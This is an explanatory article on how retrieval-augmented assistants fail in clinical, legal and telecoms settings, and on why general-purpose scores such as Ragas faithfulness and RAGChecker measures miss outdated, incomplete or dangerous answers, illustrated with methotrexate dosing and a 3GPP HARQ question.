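# Testing retrieval-augmented assistants in medicine, law and telecoms: what general-purpose scores miss

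## What is a retrieval-augmented assistant, and where can its answer go wrong?

A retrieval-augmented assistant is a program that answers questions by searching a collection of documents and having a language model write a response from the text it finds, usually with citations. The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) traces it to Meta AI in 2020. Without retrieval, a language model answers from its parameters, the numbers set during training, and has no source document to support what it writes. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) calls this a closed-book setting and retrieval an open-book one.

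Retrieval-augmented assistants are useful to doctors, lawyers and network engineers because the answers to their questions are in particular documents, those documents change, and a professional who acts on an answer needs to be able to look it up. But retrieval adds steps between the question and the answer, and each step can fail.

We can follow those steps with one question from mobile networking. How many HARQ processes can a phone run per cell on the downlink in a Release 17 network? HARQ (hybrid automatic repeat request) is the scheme by which a phone reports whether a block of data arrived intact, so that the base station can resend it if it didn't. Each process handles one block at a time and waits for the report before taking the next. Release 17 is a numbered edition of the mobile standard, which the standards body 3GPP publishes.

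Release 16 allowed at most 16 processes, according to *5G from Space* (2021), an overview of 3GPP's work on satellite networks. 3GPP planned to raise the limit to 32 in Release 17, because signals to aircraft and satellites take so long to return that all 16 processes could end up waiting. In a draft of the new text, 3GPP kept 16 as the ordinary maximum and allowed 32 only in listed cases and only for phones that support it. A good answer has to include both limits and the conditions for using 32.

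### Finding the passages

Before anyone asks a question, software splits every document into passages, also called chunks. In *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) warn that very small passages leave some questions unanswerable, while very long ones add noise to the answer. Some systems split at punctuation or the end of a paragraph, others where the subject seems to change. Telecoms standards have numbered clauses, which make natural units. Manvattira, Xu and colleagues (2025) split documents along these clauses in their system, *DeepSpecs*, and label each passage with its specification, clause, version and date. If a careless split falls between "16" and "or 32, subject to capability", the first passage is accurate but badly misleading because it omits the alternative.

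The retriever is the part of the system that ranks passages by how well they match the question. It can compare them by keyword or by vector.

Keyword retrieval scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, usually with a formula called BM25. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in full. BM25 adds up a contribution from each shared word, giving rare words more weight than common ones and discounting long passages. Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. In a passage of average length, a word that occurs f times contributes its rarity weight multiplied by f(c + 1)/(f + c), where c is a constant that the designer sets. With c at 1.2, one occurrence contributes 1.0 times the weight, two contribute about 1.4 times and ten only about 2.0 times. Keyword retrieval works well for identifiers such as "HARQ"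 but badly for paraphrases. For example, 3GPP specifications use "UE", for user equipment, where most people would write "phone", so the word "phone" in a question may match nothing.

Vector retrieval is meant to avoid this problem. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, and is trained to give nearby vectors to texts with similar meanings. The system computes and stores these vectors, called embeddings, in advance. When a question arrives, the system computes a vector for it too, and scores every passage by the dot product of the two vectors or by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. A good embedding model will place "phone" and "UE" close together, but it is also likely to place a Release 16 clause close to its Release 17 successor.

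Many systems combine the two methods. *The Revision Is the Evidence* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for auditing 5G security standards that combines them using a rule called reciprocal rank fusion. The rule gives a passage 1/(60 + its rank) for each method's list, then ranks passages by their totals. A passage ranked third in both lists scores 0.032 and places above one ranked first in one list and fiftieth in the other, which scores 0.025.

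The retriever then keeps the k passages with the highest scores and discards the rest, a method called top-k retrieval. The designer picks the number k. Some systems reorder the remaining passages with a second model, or trim them to fit the amount of text the language model can accept, and a useful passage can be lost at this stage too.

The passage that answers the question may never reach the language model, perhaps because it ranked just below the cutoff or its wording was too far from the question's. Manvattira and colleagues stress another reason in telecoms, where standards refer to other clauses to avoid repetition. A clause in specification 38.211 may define a feature whose operating conditions are given in specification 38.214, in a clause that may not resemble the question at all. DeepSpecs extracts the clause numbers from the passages it has found and looks those clauses up directly.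 If the collection lacks the answer, no retriever can help and the assistant should decline, but Barnett and colleagues note that it may still reply confidently when the question is close to the collection's subject.

A passage that matches the question but does not apply to it is harder to catch. In the HARQ case, the Release 16 version of the clause uses nearly the same words as its successor and gives the figure 16. If the retriever returns only that version, the language model copies the figure correctly and cites a real clause, but the answer is incomplete for Release 17. Anyone who checked the answer against the retrieved text would find nothing wrong.

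One remedy is to search by release number as well as by text. *TelcoAI* (2026) describes a system that takes the release number from the question and searches only passages from that release. This works only when the question names a release, so it doesn't help an engineer who leaves the release out because it seems obvious.

### Precision and recall

Two measures from library and web search describe how well a retriever has done. Precision is the fraction of the returned passages that are relevant. Recall is the fraction of the collection's relevant passages that the retriever returned.

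Suppose four passages in the collection are relevant to the HARQ question. The retriever returns five passages, three of them relevant, so precision is 3/5, or 0.6, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The designer then raises k to ten, and the retriever also returns the fourth relevant passage and four more irrelevant ones. Recall rises to 1.0 and precision falls to 4/10, or 0.4. This tradeoff is typical. As the Stanford NLP Group's *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* explains, each further irrelevant result lowers precision but leaves recall unchanged, so a longer list never lowers recall.

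Low recall means that the language model writes without a fact it needed, and low precision means that it has to pick the fact out from distracting text. Which is worse depends on the model and the question. Recall is harder to measure, because someone has to know every relevant passage in the collection, whereas precision only requires judging the passages returned. Test authors therefore often mark only one gold passage per question, the one that an expert says answers it. A retriever that returns five passages then cannot score above 0.2 on precision, and its recall on any one question is either 0 or 1.

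Both numbers also depend on what the judge counts as relevant. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge give the example of a search about red wine and heart attacks. A text about a speech that had at its heart an attack on the wine lobby closely matches the search words but is no use to a person worried about their health. Few human judges would mark that text as relevant. The Release 16 clause is harder to reject because it is on the right topic and looks like an answer. A judge who marks by topic will call it relevant, and the precision score will be too high.

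### Writing the answer

The system then puts the question and the k passages into a prompt, and the language model, called the generator in this role, writes an answer from them. Three more kinds of error can occur at this step, even when the retriever has found the right passages.

The generator may fail to use the right passage even when it has been retrieved. Barnett and colleagues attribute this mostly to noise or contradictions in the retrieved text. For example, if the Release 16 and Release 17 clauses are both retrieved, the wrong figure can end up in the answer. Magesh and colleagues describe another cause in law. A general rule may appear far more often than its exception in the model's training text, and the output may then follow the training text instead of the passage in the prompt. The same could happen with HARQ if the model was trained on years of writing about earlier releases,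 where the figure 16 appears many times.

A claim (one self-contained factual statement) can also come from the model's parameters, with no retrieved passage to support it. For example, the answer to the HARQ question might include a limit for the uplink even though none of the retrieved passages deals with the uplink. Such a claim is awkward to grade because it may well be true. If the generator cites one of the retrieved clauses for it, however, that source does not support the claim. Magesh and colleagues call such answers "misgrounded", and use the same term for answers that cite a source that does not apply to the case.

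An answer can also go wrong by leaving something out. The right clause supports the statement "A Release 17 phone can run up to 32 HARQ processes per cell", but the statement omits that this holds only in some cases and only for phones with the capability. An engineer who relies on it may configure a network to use 32 processes with phones that cannot support them. Barnett and colleagues classify an answer as incomplete when the generator left out information that was in the prompt, but the reader gets the same answer if the retriever never found that information.

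The answer alone rarely shows which step failed. A reply of "16" could mean that the Release 17 passage ranked too low, that the older clause took its place, or that the generator had the right text and wrote something else. Each failure needs a different fix, so a tester has to look at the retrieved passages as well as the answer.

### Clinical guidance, case law and mobile standards

The same five errors can occur with any collection. How likely they are, and how much harm they do, depends on the documents.

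Recommendations in clinical guidelines and drug labels usually apply to a certain group of patients, such as adults or people with normal kidney function. US drug labels list the dosage and the contraindications (the conditions that rule the drug out) in separate numbered sections, so a system that cuts the label into passages is likely to separate them. Someone who asks for the dose of metformin, a common diabetes drug, may get a correct figure from the dosage section and no mention that severe kidney impairment rules the drug out. For a patient with failing kidneys, that omission could cause a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. A one-word error can also be fatal, since patients take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis weekly and the same dose taken daily can kill them.

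Legal research in common-law countries relies heavily on court opinions, which build on earlier ones. A ruling from one jurisdiction may not bind a court in another, and a later court may overrule an opinion without changing its text. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* that courts should test abortion restrictions by whether they place an "undue burden" on the woman. It overruled that decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* in 2022, and courts now apply the much more lenient test of rational basis review. Three decades of opinions that apply the old test remain in the databases, and they closely match questions about abortion restrictions. Magesh and colleagues point out that a case no court has overturned may itself describe *Casey* as good law, so checking the status of the cited case isn't enough.

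A legal question may also have no single passage that answers it. The rule may emerge only from several opinions read together, or the question may be new and not settled by any document. A lawyer who relies on a bad answer can mislead a client or a court. Magesh and colleagues think a real citation attached to a wrong proposition may be more dangerous than an invented case, because the reader has to open and understand the source to notice the problem.

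Telecoms standards also change over time. The 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) began in 1998 to specify a third-generation mobile system, and its work now covers 4G and 5G. Member companies propose the text, working groups discuss it, and quarterly plenary meetings approve it, according to 3GPP's introduction to the project. Each numbered release is a set of specifications from which engineers can build a complete mobile system, and it adds functions to the previous release. 3GPP completed Release 19 in December 2025, according to Lipford's *3GPP completes Release 19, while progress begins on 6G work*. Release 20 contains studies for 6G, and the first 6G specifications will follow in Release 21, which Ericsson expects to run until the end of 2028 (*6G standardization timeline, key milestones, and RAN decisions*).

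A new 3GPP release does not replace the old one. 3GPP freezes each release on a certain date and then adds no new functions to it, because it believes that equipment built to the same release would otherwise become incompatible. Corrections continue, and 3GPP's *Releases* says to expect a considerable number of them for at least two years after a release's end date. In the version number 17.3.0, the 17 is the release, the 3 increases with each round of technical changes, and the 0 increases with editorial changes. The newest document is therefore not always the right one to use. An engineer with Release 16 equipment needs the Release 16 text with its latest corrections, even though later releases exist. For this reason, Dong and colleagues use both the release and the date to decide which version of a clause is current.

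A wrong value can slow a link. If each HARQ process carries one millisecond of data, 16 of them keep the link busy for about 16 milliseconds. If the report takes 30 milliseconds to come back, transmission stops nearly half the time, which a limit of 32 would have prevented. An outdated answer can also weaken security, because many changes to the standard fix a known weakness, and a manufacturer who builds from the superseded clause leaves that weakness in place.

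## How are general-purpose RAG scores computed?

Developers of retrieval-augmented assistants make many changes, such as using longer passages, another embedding model or a new prompt, and need to know after each one whether the answers got better. Having doctors or lawyers reread several hundred answers every time would take too much of their time and cost too much. Developers therefore rely on automatic scores meant for any subject, usually numbers between 0 and 1. Some scores compare the answer with a reference answer that an expert or the test's author wrote in advance. Others need only the question, the retrieved passages and the answer.

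### Word overlap and similarity

BLEU, developed for machine translation, measures the share of the answer's words and short phrases that also occur in the reference answer. ROUGE, developed for summarization, mainly measures how much of the reference occurs in the answer. BERTScore compares word embeddings instead of words, so "doctor" can partly match "physician".

These scores can be badly wrong when a single word matters. Suppose the reference reads "Take 7.5 mg of methotrexate once weekly". The answer "Take 7.5 mg of methotrexate once daily" shares six of its seven words with the reference, but could kill a patient who follows it. The correct answer "Methotrexate is a weekly tablet, starting at 7.5 mg" shares only four. BERTScore is unlikely to help much, because "daily" and "weekly" appear in similar sentences and so tend to have similar embeddings. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) write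 in *RAGChecker* that such scores work well for concise answers but miss finer distinctions in longer ones.

### The Ragas scores

In *Ragas*, Es, James and colleagues (2023) proposed three scores for developers who have no reference answers, which the researchers thought was usual. Their software toolkit, also called Ragas, uses an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. In 2023 the judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

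Faithfulness is the best known of the three scores. The judge first splits the answer into claims. It then receives the list of claims with the retrieved passages and marks each claim yes or no according to whether the passages support it.

faithfulness = claims that the retrieved passages support / all claims in the answer

The toolkit still uses this formula. *Faithfulness*, a page in the current Ragas documentation, includes an example in which the retrieved passage gives Einstein's date of birth as 14 March 1879, and the answer is that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The passage supports only one of the answer's two claims, that he was born in Germany, so the score is 0.5.

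For answer relevance, the judge works backwards. It reads the answer and writes several questions that the answer might be responding to. An embedding model turns these and the user's question into vectors, and the score is the average cosine between them:

answer relevance = (cos(q, q₁) + cos(q, q₂) + … + cos(q, qₙ)) / n

Here q is the user's question and q₁ to qₙ are the judge's questions. The judge now writes three by default, according to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*. If a user asks where France is and what its capital is, and the answer gives only the location, the judge's questions will all be about location and the score will fall. The score doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so an answer that named Lyon as the capital would score about as well as one that named Paris.

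The size of the score is also hard to interpret. Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* that some embedding models give high cosine similarities even to unrelated sentences. A score of 0.8 may therefore be good with one model and poor with another.

Context relevance is about the retriever. The judge copies out the sentences in the retrieved passages that could help to answer the question.

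context relevance = sentences copied out / all sentences in the retrieved passages

If the passages contain 40 sentences and two of them fully answer the question, the score is 0.05. A low score may therefore mean only that the passages are long. Es and colleagues found this score the hardest of the three to judge, because the model struggled to pick out the crucial sentences in long texts.

Ragas also has scores that need a reference answer. Roychowdhury and colleagues at Ericsson, who compared the scores with the opinions of telecoms experts, give the formulas for three of them. Answer similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answer and the reference. For factual correctness, the judge counts the claims that appear in both texts (true positives, TP), only in the answer (false positives, FP) and only in the reference (false negatives, FN).

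factual correctness = TP / (TP + 0.5 × (FP + FN))

This is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision, TP/(TP + FP), and recall, TP/(TP + FN). Both have the same form as in document search, but are calculated from claims instead of passages.

Answer correctness combines the two scores:

answer correctness = 0.75 × factual correctness + 0.25 × answer similarity

Suppose the reference is "Einstein was born in 1879 in Germany" and the answer is "Einstein was born in Spain in 1879". The year is a true positive, Spain a false positive and Germany a false negative, so factual correctness is 1/(1 + 0.5 × 2), or 0.5. Because the two sentences are very similar, their embeddings might have a cosine similarity of 0.9, which would make answer correctness 0.6. Users can change the weights, as Ragas' *Answer Correctness* explains.

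Other settings can also change the score considerably. Ragas' *Factual Correctness* reports F1 by default, but users can select precision instead. If the reference gives the location and height of the Eiffel Tower and the answer gives only the location, F1 is 0.67 but precision is 1.0, because precision ignores omissions. Users can also choose how finely the judge divides sentences into claims. A sentence about Einstein's profession, relativity and quantum mechanics may count as one claim or three, so one mistake can make the whole sentence count as wrong or only a third of it. Two teams that both report a factual correctness of 0.85 may therefore have measured different things.

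Ragas (2026) released version 0.4.3 of the toolkit in January. Besides the claim-counting scores, the toolkit now includes some that the judge assigns directly. For answer accuracy, according to Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics*, the judge responds to two prompts, each time marking agreement with the reference as 0, 2 or 4, and the software rescales the marks and averages them. The judge now marks context relevance directly too, so a recent value is not comparable with one from the 2023 formula.

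### RAGChecker

Ru and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, designed RAGChecker to show which part of a system caused an error. It requires a reference answer for every question. A language model extracts the claims from the system's answer and the reference answer, and a checker decides whether a given text supports each claim. RAGChecker then computes precision, recall and F1 as described above.

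Every claim in an answer falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the reference supports it and whether a retrieved passage does. The table shows the percentage of claims in each group, averaged over ten collections of questions, for one of the eight systems that Ru and colleagues tested in 2024. That system combined the retriever E5-Mistral with the generator Llama 3 70B, both of which are now old.

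| | In the reference | Not in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| **In a retrieved passage** | correct and supported: 59.8 | noise sensitivity: 36.0 |
| **In no retrieved passage** | self-knowledge: 0.8 | hallucination: 3.3 |

Faithfulness is the sum of the top row, about 96%, and precision is the sum of the left column, about 61%. More than a third of the claims came from the retrieved text but did not match the reference answer, and these claims count as successes in the faithfulness score.

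The name "noise sensitivity" comes from the idea that the generator has picked up unhelpful text. RAGChecker splits the score by whether the claim came from a relevant or an irrelevant passage, and counts a passage as relevant if it supports at least one claim in the reference. Relevant passages accounted for 31.7 of the 36 points, so the generator was mostly repeating other material from passages that also contained something useful.

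Not all of those claims were false, because RAGChecker counts a claim as incorrect whenever the reference does not support it. Ragas has adopted the measure. In the example in Ragas' *Noise Sensitivity*, the answer claims that an Indian insurance company contributes to the country's financial stability. A retrieved passage supports this, but the claim counts as an error because the reference answer doesn't mention it. RAGChecker defines "hallucination" as the share of the answer's claims that neither the reference nor any retrieved passage supports, and a few of these may also be true.

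Two more formulas start from the claims in the reference:

claim recall = reference claims found in the retrieved passages / all reference claims

context utilization = reference claims found in both the passages and the answer / reference claims found in the passages

Claim recall measures whether the retriever found what a good answer needs, and context utilization measures how much of that the generator used. RAGChecker also reports context precision, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant. Ragas' *Context Recall* describes the same measure as claim recall under another name.

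Ru and colleagues also raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 20 in three subjects. Claim recall rose from 61.5% to 77.6% and faithfulness from 88.1% to 92.2%, but F1 rose only from 51.7% to 53.4%. The extra passages probably helped the generator, but they also gave each claim more text to match, which can raise faithfulness without improving the answer.

### A clinical answer with ten claims

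Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's assistant how an adult with rheumatoid arthritis should start methotrexate. The assistant searches the hospital's guideline and writes an answer with these ten claims. Both the guideline and the answer are invented for this example.

1. Methotrexate is a common first drug for rheumatoid arthritis.
2. The starting dose is 7.5 mg once a week.
3. The patient takes it as a tablet.
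4. The doctor can raise the dose gradually.
5. Folic acid reduces the side effects.
6. The patient needs a blood count before starting.
7. The patient needs a liver test before starting.
8. The patient needs a kidney test before starting.
9. Improvement usually takes several weeks.
10. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug for this disease in 1988.

The retrieved passages support all ten claims, so faithfulness is 10/10, or 1.0. If the second claim said "once a day" instead of "once a week", the passages would support only nine and the score would be 0.9. The score would also be 0.9 if the dose were right but the approval year were wrongly given as 1998. The two errors lower the score equally because each is one claim out of ten, even though the wrong dose could kill the patient and the wrong year would not affect anyone's treatment.

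Next, suppose the retriever returns passages from an old edition of the guideline, which gave a starting dose of 15 mg a week. The hospital has since halved that dose. The generator copies everything correctly, including the old dose. Faithfulness is 1.0 because the passages support every claim, but the patient would start on twice the recommended dose. An answer copied correctly from the outdated mobile standard in the previous section would also score 1.0.

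The answer also contains no warning about pregnancy. Methotrexate can cause severe birth defects, and pregnant patients with rheumatoid arthritis must not take it. Omitting the warning doesn't lower the faithfulness score, because the formula counts only the claims an answer makes. This also makes a very short answer the easiest way to get a perfect score. If the retrieved passages supported the warning, adding it would make the score 11/11, which is still 1.0. If they didn't mention pregnancy, adding this true and essential warning would lower the score to 10/11, or 0.91.

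Answer relevance would not reveal the wrong dose either. A judge would write much the same question from the weekly version as from the daily one, such as "How should an adult begin methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis?"

Even so, some guidance for developers treats faithfulness as a measure of accuracy. Red Hat's *AutoRAG evaluation metrics* recommends optimizing for it when accuracy and traceability are critical, such as in legal work, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* calls it especially crucial where accuracy is vital. The advice is reasonable for traceability, but it works for accuracy only if the collection is current and the retriever has found the passage that applies.

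For comparison with the same answer, a rheumatologist writes a reference answer with ten claims: the first nine above and the pregnancy warning. She leaves out the approval date because no one needs it to treat the patient.

| Version of the answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ten true claims, no pregnancy warning | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| The same, with the dose "once a day" | 0.9 | 0.8 |
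| The same, with the wrong approval year | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The same, with the dose from the old edition | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Ten true claims and the pregnancy warning | 1.0 | 0.95 |

The version with the daily dose shares eight claims with the reference. The daily dose and the approval date are false positives, and the weekly dose and the warning are false negatives. Factual correctness is therefore 8/(8 + 0.5 × 4), or 0.8. The approval date is a false positive in every row, whether or not the year is right, because the reference doesn't mention it.

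Factual correctness orders these answers better than faithfulness does, because the two dangerous doses score lowest and the warning raises the score. But the gaps are small, with the answer that could kill a patient scoring only 0.1 below the one with a wrong year. Answer correctness narrows that gap further, because changing one word hardly changes the embedding. If answer similarity is 0.96 for both, they score 0.84 and about 0.92.

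RAGChecker's measures help find the cause. If the retrieved passages don't contain the pregnancy warning, claim recall is 9/10 and context utilization is 9/9, so the developer should work on the retriever. If the passages do contain it, claim recall is 10/10 and context utilization is 9/10, so the generator left the warning out. The measures also separate the two wrong doses. The daily dose counts as hallucination because no passage supports it, while the old edition's dose counts as noise sensitivity.

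### From false claims to flawed answers

Developers usually report an average over a whole test. Suppose 97% of claims are correct and each answer contains ten claims. Ten is typical, since the systems that Ru and colleagues tested averaged between 9 and 12. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims are correct is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 0.74, so about 26% of answers contain at least one false claim. With twelve claims per answer, the figure is about 31%.

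For 95% of ten-claim answers to be free of error, the assistant would need to get about 99.5% of claims right. Raising that rate from 97% to 99.5% would cut the number of flawed answers by about four-fifths, though the change looks minor in a table of results.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification. Real errors probably cluster to some degree, because one wrong passage can spoil several claims at once. In a test with 100 answers and 1,000 claims, a score of 97% means 30 false claims. These could be spread over 30 answers, leaving 70 free of error, or concentrated in three, leaving 97. The average is the same in both cases, but the toolkits already compute a result for each answer, so a developer can easily count the answers with no false claim and report that number too.

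### What the reference answer must contain

Comparing a response with a reference answer can reveal the outdated dose and the missing warning, which a faithfulness score cannot. How well the comparison works depends on what the reference answer's author included.

The reference answer has to be current. If the rheumatologist wrote hers before the hospital halved the starting dose, an answer with the old dose scores higher than one with the correct dose. Someone therefore has to review the references whenever the guideline changes. If a question is about a particular edition or release, its reference should name that edition or release.

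The reference answer has to include the warnings and exceptions that an expert would insist on. Claim recall counts only the claims in the reference, so if the reference doesn't mention pregnancy, an assistant that never retrieves the pregnancy warning can still score 1.0. Each claim also has to include any conditions that apply to it. For the HARQ question in the previous section, a reference that gives only 32 as the maximum would match an answer that omits the phone's capability, and the error would go unnoticed.

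It also has to cover true statements that a good answer may include but doesn't need, or the tester has to allow for them in some other way. Otherwise precision and F1 fall when the assistant adds something useful. Measuring only recall avoids this problem, but then false additions don't lower the score.

References of this kind take an expert's time to write, and the RAGChecker benchmark saves some of that time by using a language model. Its 4,162 questions cover ten subjects, including biomedicine but neither law nor telecoms. For most subjects, Ru and colleagues had GPT-4 expand short human answers into long ones, using passages that people had marked as containing the answer, and kept only the long answers whose claims the passages supported. The resulting references are faithful to their sources, but not necessarily complete by a professional's standard, because nobody asked an expert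 what a safe answer would need. The same version of GPT-4 was one of the four generators tested, which may have helped its scores.

Recall gives every claim in the reference equal weight, even when the reference is perfect. Omitting the pregnancy warning lowers recall from 1.0 to 0.9, and so does omitting the fact that improvement takes several weeks. The rheumatologist can leave trivia out of the reference, as she did with the approval date, but she can't make one included fact count more than another.

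### Agreement with human raters

Es and colleagues tested their three scores on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, two people chose the better of two answers or two sets of passages, and the researchers counted how often the chosen one also scored higher. This happened in 95% of cases for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance, where guessing would give 50%.

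The 95% comes from comparing an answer written with the Wikipedia page available to one written without it. The pages covered events too recent for the model to have learned about in training, so the answer written without the page had to be largely guesswork. Telling these two apart is much easier than finding one wrong word in an otherwise faithful answer, as a clinical test requires.

Later comparisons were less favorable to Ragas. *ARES* (2023) describes a rival system with judges tailored to each part of the assistant, and reports that it was 59.3 percentage points more accurate than Ragas on context relevance and 14.4 points more accurate on answer relevance. Ru and colleagues asked ten annotators to compare 280 pairs of answers for correctness, completeness and overall quality. They computed how strongly each score correlated with the annotators' preferences, where 1 is a perfect match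 and 0 is no relationship.

| Score | Correctness | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ragas faithfulness | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| BLEU | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Ragas answer correctness | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Ragas answer similarity | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RAGChecker | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| A second human annotator | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Faithfulness barely predicted which answer people would prefer, which is strong evidence against using it as a substitute for correctness. It may still measure whether the passages support an answer, since the annotators were not asked about that. All the other scores in the table use the reference answer. BLEU did about as well as Ragas answer correctness, even though it only counts matching words and phrases.

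The annotation design probably helped the scores that use a reference. To make the work easier, Ru and colleagues showed the annotators critiques in which GPT-4 had compared each answer with the reference. People who read such critiques are likely to notice the same differences that a reference-based score counts. RAGChecker's lead also depends on the statistic. When the researchers correlated ranks instead of raw values, answer similarity had a slightly higher correlation than RAGChecker on completeness (0.61 against 0.58).

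Ragas-style scores did better in a more recent comparison. *ragR* (2026) introduces a version of the scores for the programming language R and compares them with the judgments of two human annotators on three document collections. The scores generally matched the annotators' judgments, but differed more on context precision and on identifying unsupported statements, the step that faithfulness depends on.

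## Do the general scores agree with telecoms engineers?

Roychowdhury and colleagues tested this at Ericsson in July 2024. They built an assistant for mobile standards, scored its answers with six Ragas scores, and had telecoms experts assess whether the same answers were correct. The Ragas scores had been conflicting with the experts' opinions, and it was hard to see why. They therefore modified the toolkit to save every intermediate step, such as the list of claims and the verdict on each, so that the experts could check these steps as well as the final score.

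The questions came from TeleQuAD, a collection that telecoms experts wrote from 3GPP documents. The test used 715 questions on 14 documents from Release 15, and training used another 5,167 questions. Every question has a reference answer and a gold passage, the section of the standard that contains the answer. Each published sample question is about a single fact, such as where the network stores a subscriber's profile.

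The retriever returned only one passage per question, whereas most assistants retrieve several. This let the researchers compare answers written from the right section with answers written from a wrong one. The generators were Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, both long since replaced. In the base setting, which combined Mistral-7B with an off-the-shelf embedding model, Mistral-7B also graded its own answers.

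### Answers from the right and the wrong passage

In the base setting, the retriever found the gold passage for 502 questions and a wrong one for the other 213. The table gives the mean scores.

| Score | Right passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Answer relevance | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Context relevance | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Answer similarity | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Answer correctness | 0.76 | 0.33 |
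| Factual correctness | 0.77 | 0.24 |

Every score was lower when the passage was wrong, but some hardly changed. Answer relevance fell by only 0.04. Faithfulness fell further, to 0.71, which is still high for answers based on the wrong section of a standard. Mistral-7B mostly repeated the passage it was given, so the wrong section supported most of its claims. Factual correctness fell by more than two-thirds because it compares the answer with the expert's reference.

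The researchers also fine-tuned Mistral-7B, training it further on telecoms questions and answers. After this training, its faithfulness when given a wrong passage fell from 0.71 to 0.58, while its factual correctness rose from 0.24 to 0.36. Roychowdhury and colleagues concluded that the model was now answering from what it had learned in training, though they would have preferred it to decline. The two scores should move in opposite directions in this case, so the result is good evidence that faithfulness does measure support from the passage.

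### Three unreliable scores

Roychowdhury and colleagues advise against context relevance, answer relevance and answer similarity.

Context relevance depends too much on the length of the passage, so a higher value isn't clearly better. One question asked which documents specify the events an operator can charge for. The answer was correct and the judge copied out the one sentence that supported it, but context relevance was only 0.018.

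For answer relevance, the experts found that some of the judge's questions were incorrect or trivial rewordings. The larger problem, which also affects answer similarity, is that cosine values depend on the embedding model. With the right passage, mean answer relevance was 0.78 with one embedding model and 0.90 with another. It dropped to 0.55 when the researchers adapted the first model to telecoms. Factual correctness was 0.76 or 0.77 in all three cases, so the answers had barely changed. A developer who saw only answer relevance might have wrongly concluded that the adapted model had made the assistant much worse.

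Adapting an embedding model can lower its similarity values and still make it better at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. Ericsson's *Evaluating Generative AI for telecom*, a 2025 follow-up, gives an example with one relevant and two irrelevant passages. A general embedding model gave the relevant passage 0.72 and the irrelevant ones 0.57 and 0.60. A telecoms model gave the relevant passage a lower value, 0.62, but gave the irrelevant ones only 0.21 and 0.22.

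The two remaining scores, faithfulness and answer correctness, matched the experts' judgments fairly well. Answer similarity makes up a quarter of the answer correctness score, so the researchers dropped that part and used factual correctness alone.

### How often a high score meant a correct answer

The experts then judged every answer from Mistral-7B and its fine-tuned versions. The researchers calculated how often an answer was correct when it scored above 0.7, and how often it was wrong when it scored below 0.3.

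| | Faithfulness | Factual correctness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scores above 0.7: answer correct** | | | |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 87% | 87% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 76% | 96% | 97% |
| **Scores below 0.3: answer wrong** | | | |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 72% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 70% | 79% | 86% |

The results only partly support Roychowdhury and colleagues' conclusion that faithfulness and factual correctness agree well with human judgment and that developers can rely on them. The base model's answers were correct 87% of the time when both scores were high, and just as often when factual correctness was high regardless of faithfulness. Almost all the useful information came from factual correctness, which needs an expert's reference answer. Faithfulness helped identify bad answers, as the share that were wrong rose from 72% to 84% when both scores were low.

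The 74% for faithfulness partly reflects how many answers were correct overall. Average factual correctness across all 715 questions was about 0.61, so the experts may have accepted about 65% of the answers. If so, an answer with a high faithfulness score was only about nine percentage points more likely to be correct than the average answer.

The 97% after fine-tuning should be read with similar caution. Fine-tuning raised factual correctness whether the passage was right or wrong, so more of the answers were probably correct. The model was also trained on the same kind of reference answers that the judge used, which may have made its answers easier to grade.

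Even with both scores above 0.7, about 13% of the base model's answers were wrong. The test was also easier than real use because all the documents belonged to Release 15. The retriever therefore could not make the error in the HARQ example, where it returned the right clause from the wrong release.

### A correct answer that scored 0, and a refusal that scored 1

An example from the appendix shows how the scores can mark down a correct answer. The question asks what CAMEL Phase 3, which lets subscribers use their home operator's services while roaming, is a prerequisite for. The assistant correctly answered MSP Phase 2, a feature that gives one subscriber several profiles, such as one for work and one for private calls. Answer correctness was 0.926. Answer similarity accounts for the missing 0.074, so it must have been only about 0.70.

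The same answer scored 0 for faithfulness. The judge split one simple claim into several statements and rejected them all, on the grounds that MSP Phase 2 uses certain features of CAMEL Phase 3 but doesn't necessarily require it. Yet when the same judge calculated context relevance, it copied the passage's sentence "CAMEL Phase 3 is a pre-requisite for MSP Phase 2". The experts said the judge had overcomplicated the task.

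The other question is which bandwidth is suitable for six paths in a channel model, a mathematical description of how a radio signal reaches a receiver along several paths. The assistant replied that it had found no answer in the text. The reply still got a perfect faithfulness score of 1, because the judge agreed that the passage didn't name a suitable bandwidth.

Answer correctness was 0.588, and even that score is debatable. The judge gave credit for the statement that six paths may not suit bandwidths above 5 MHz, but marked the reply incomplete for not giving 5 MHz as the suitable bandwidth. The experts pointed out that the passage never describes 5 MHz as suitable.

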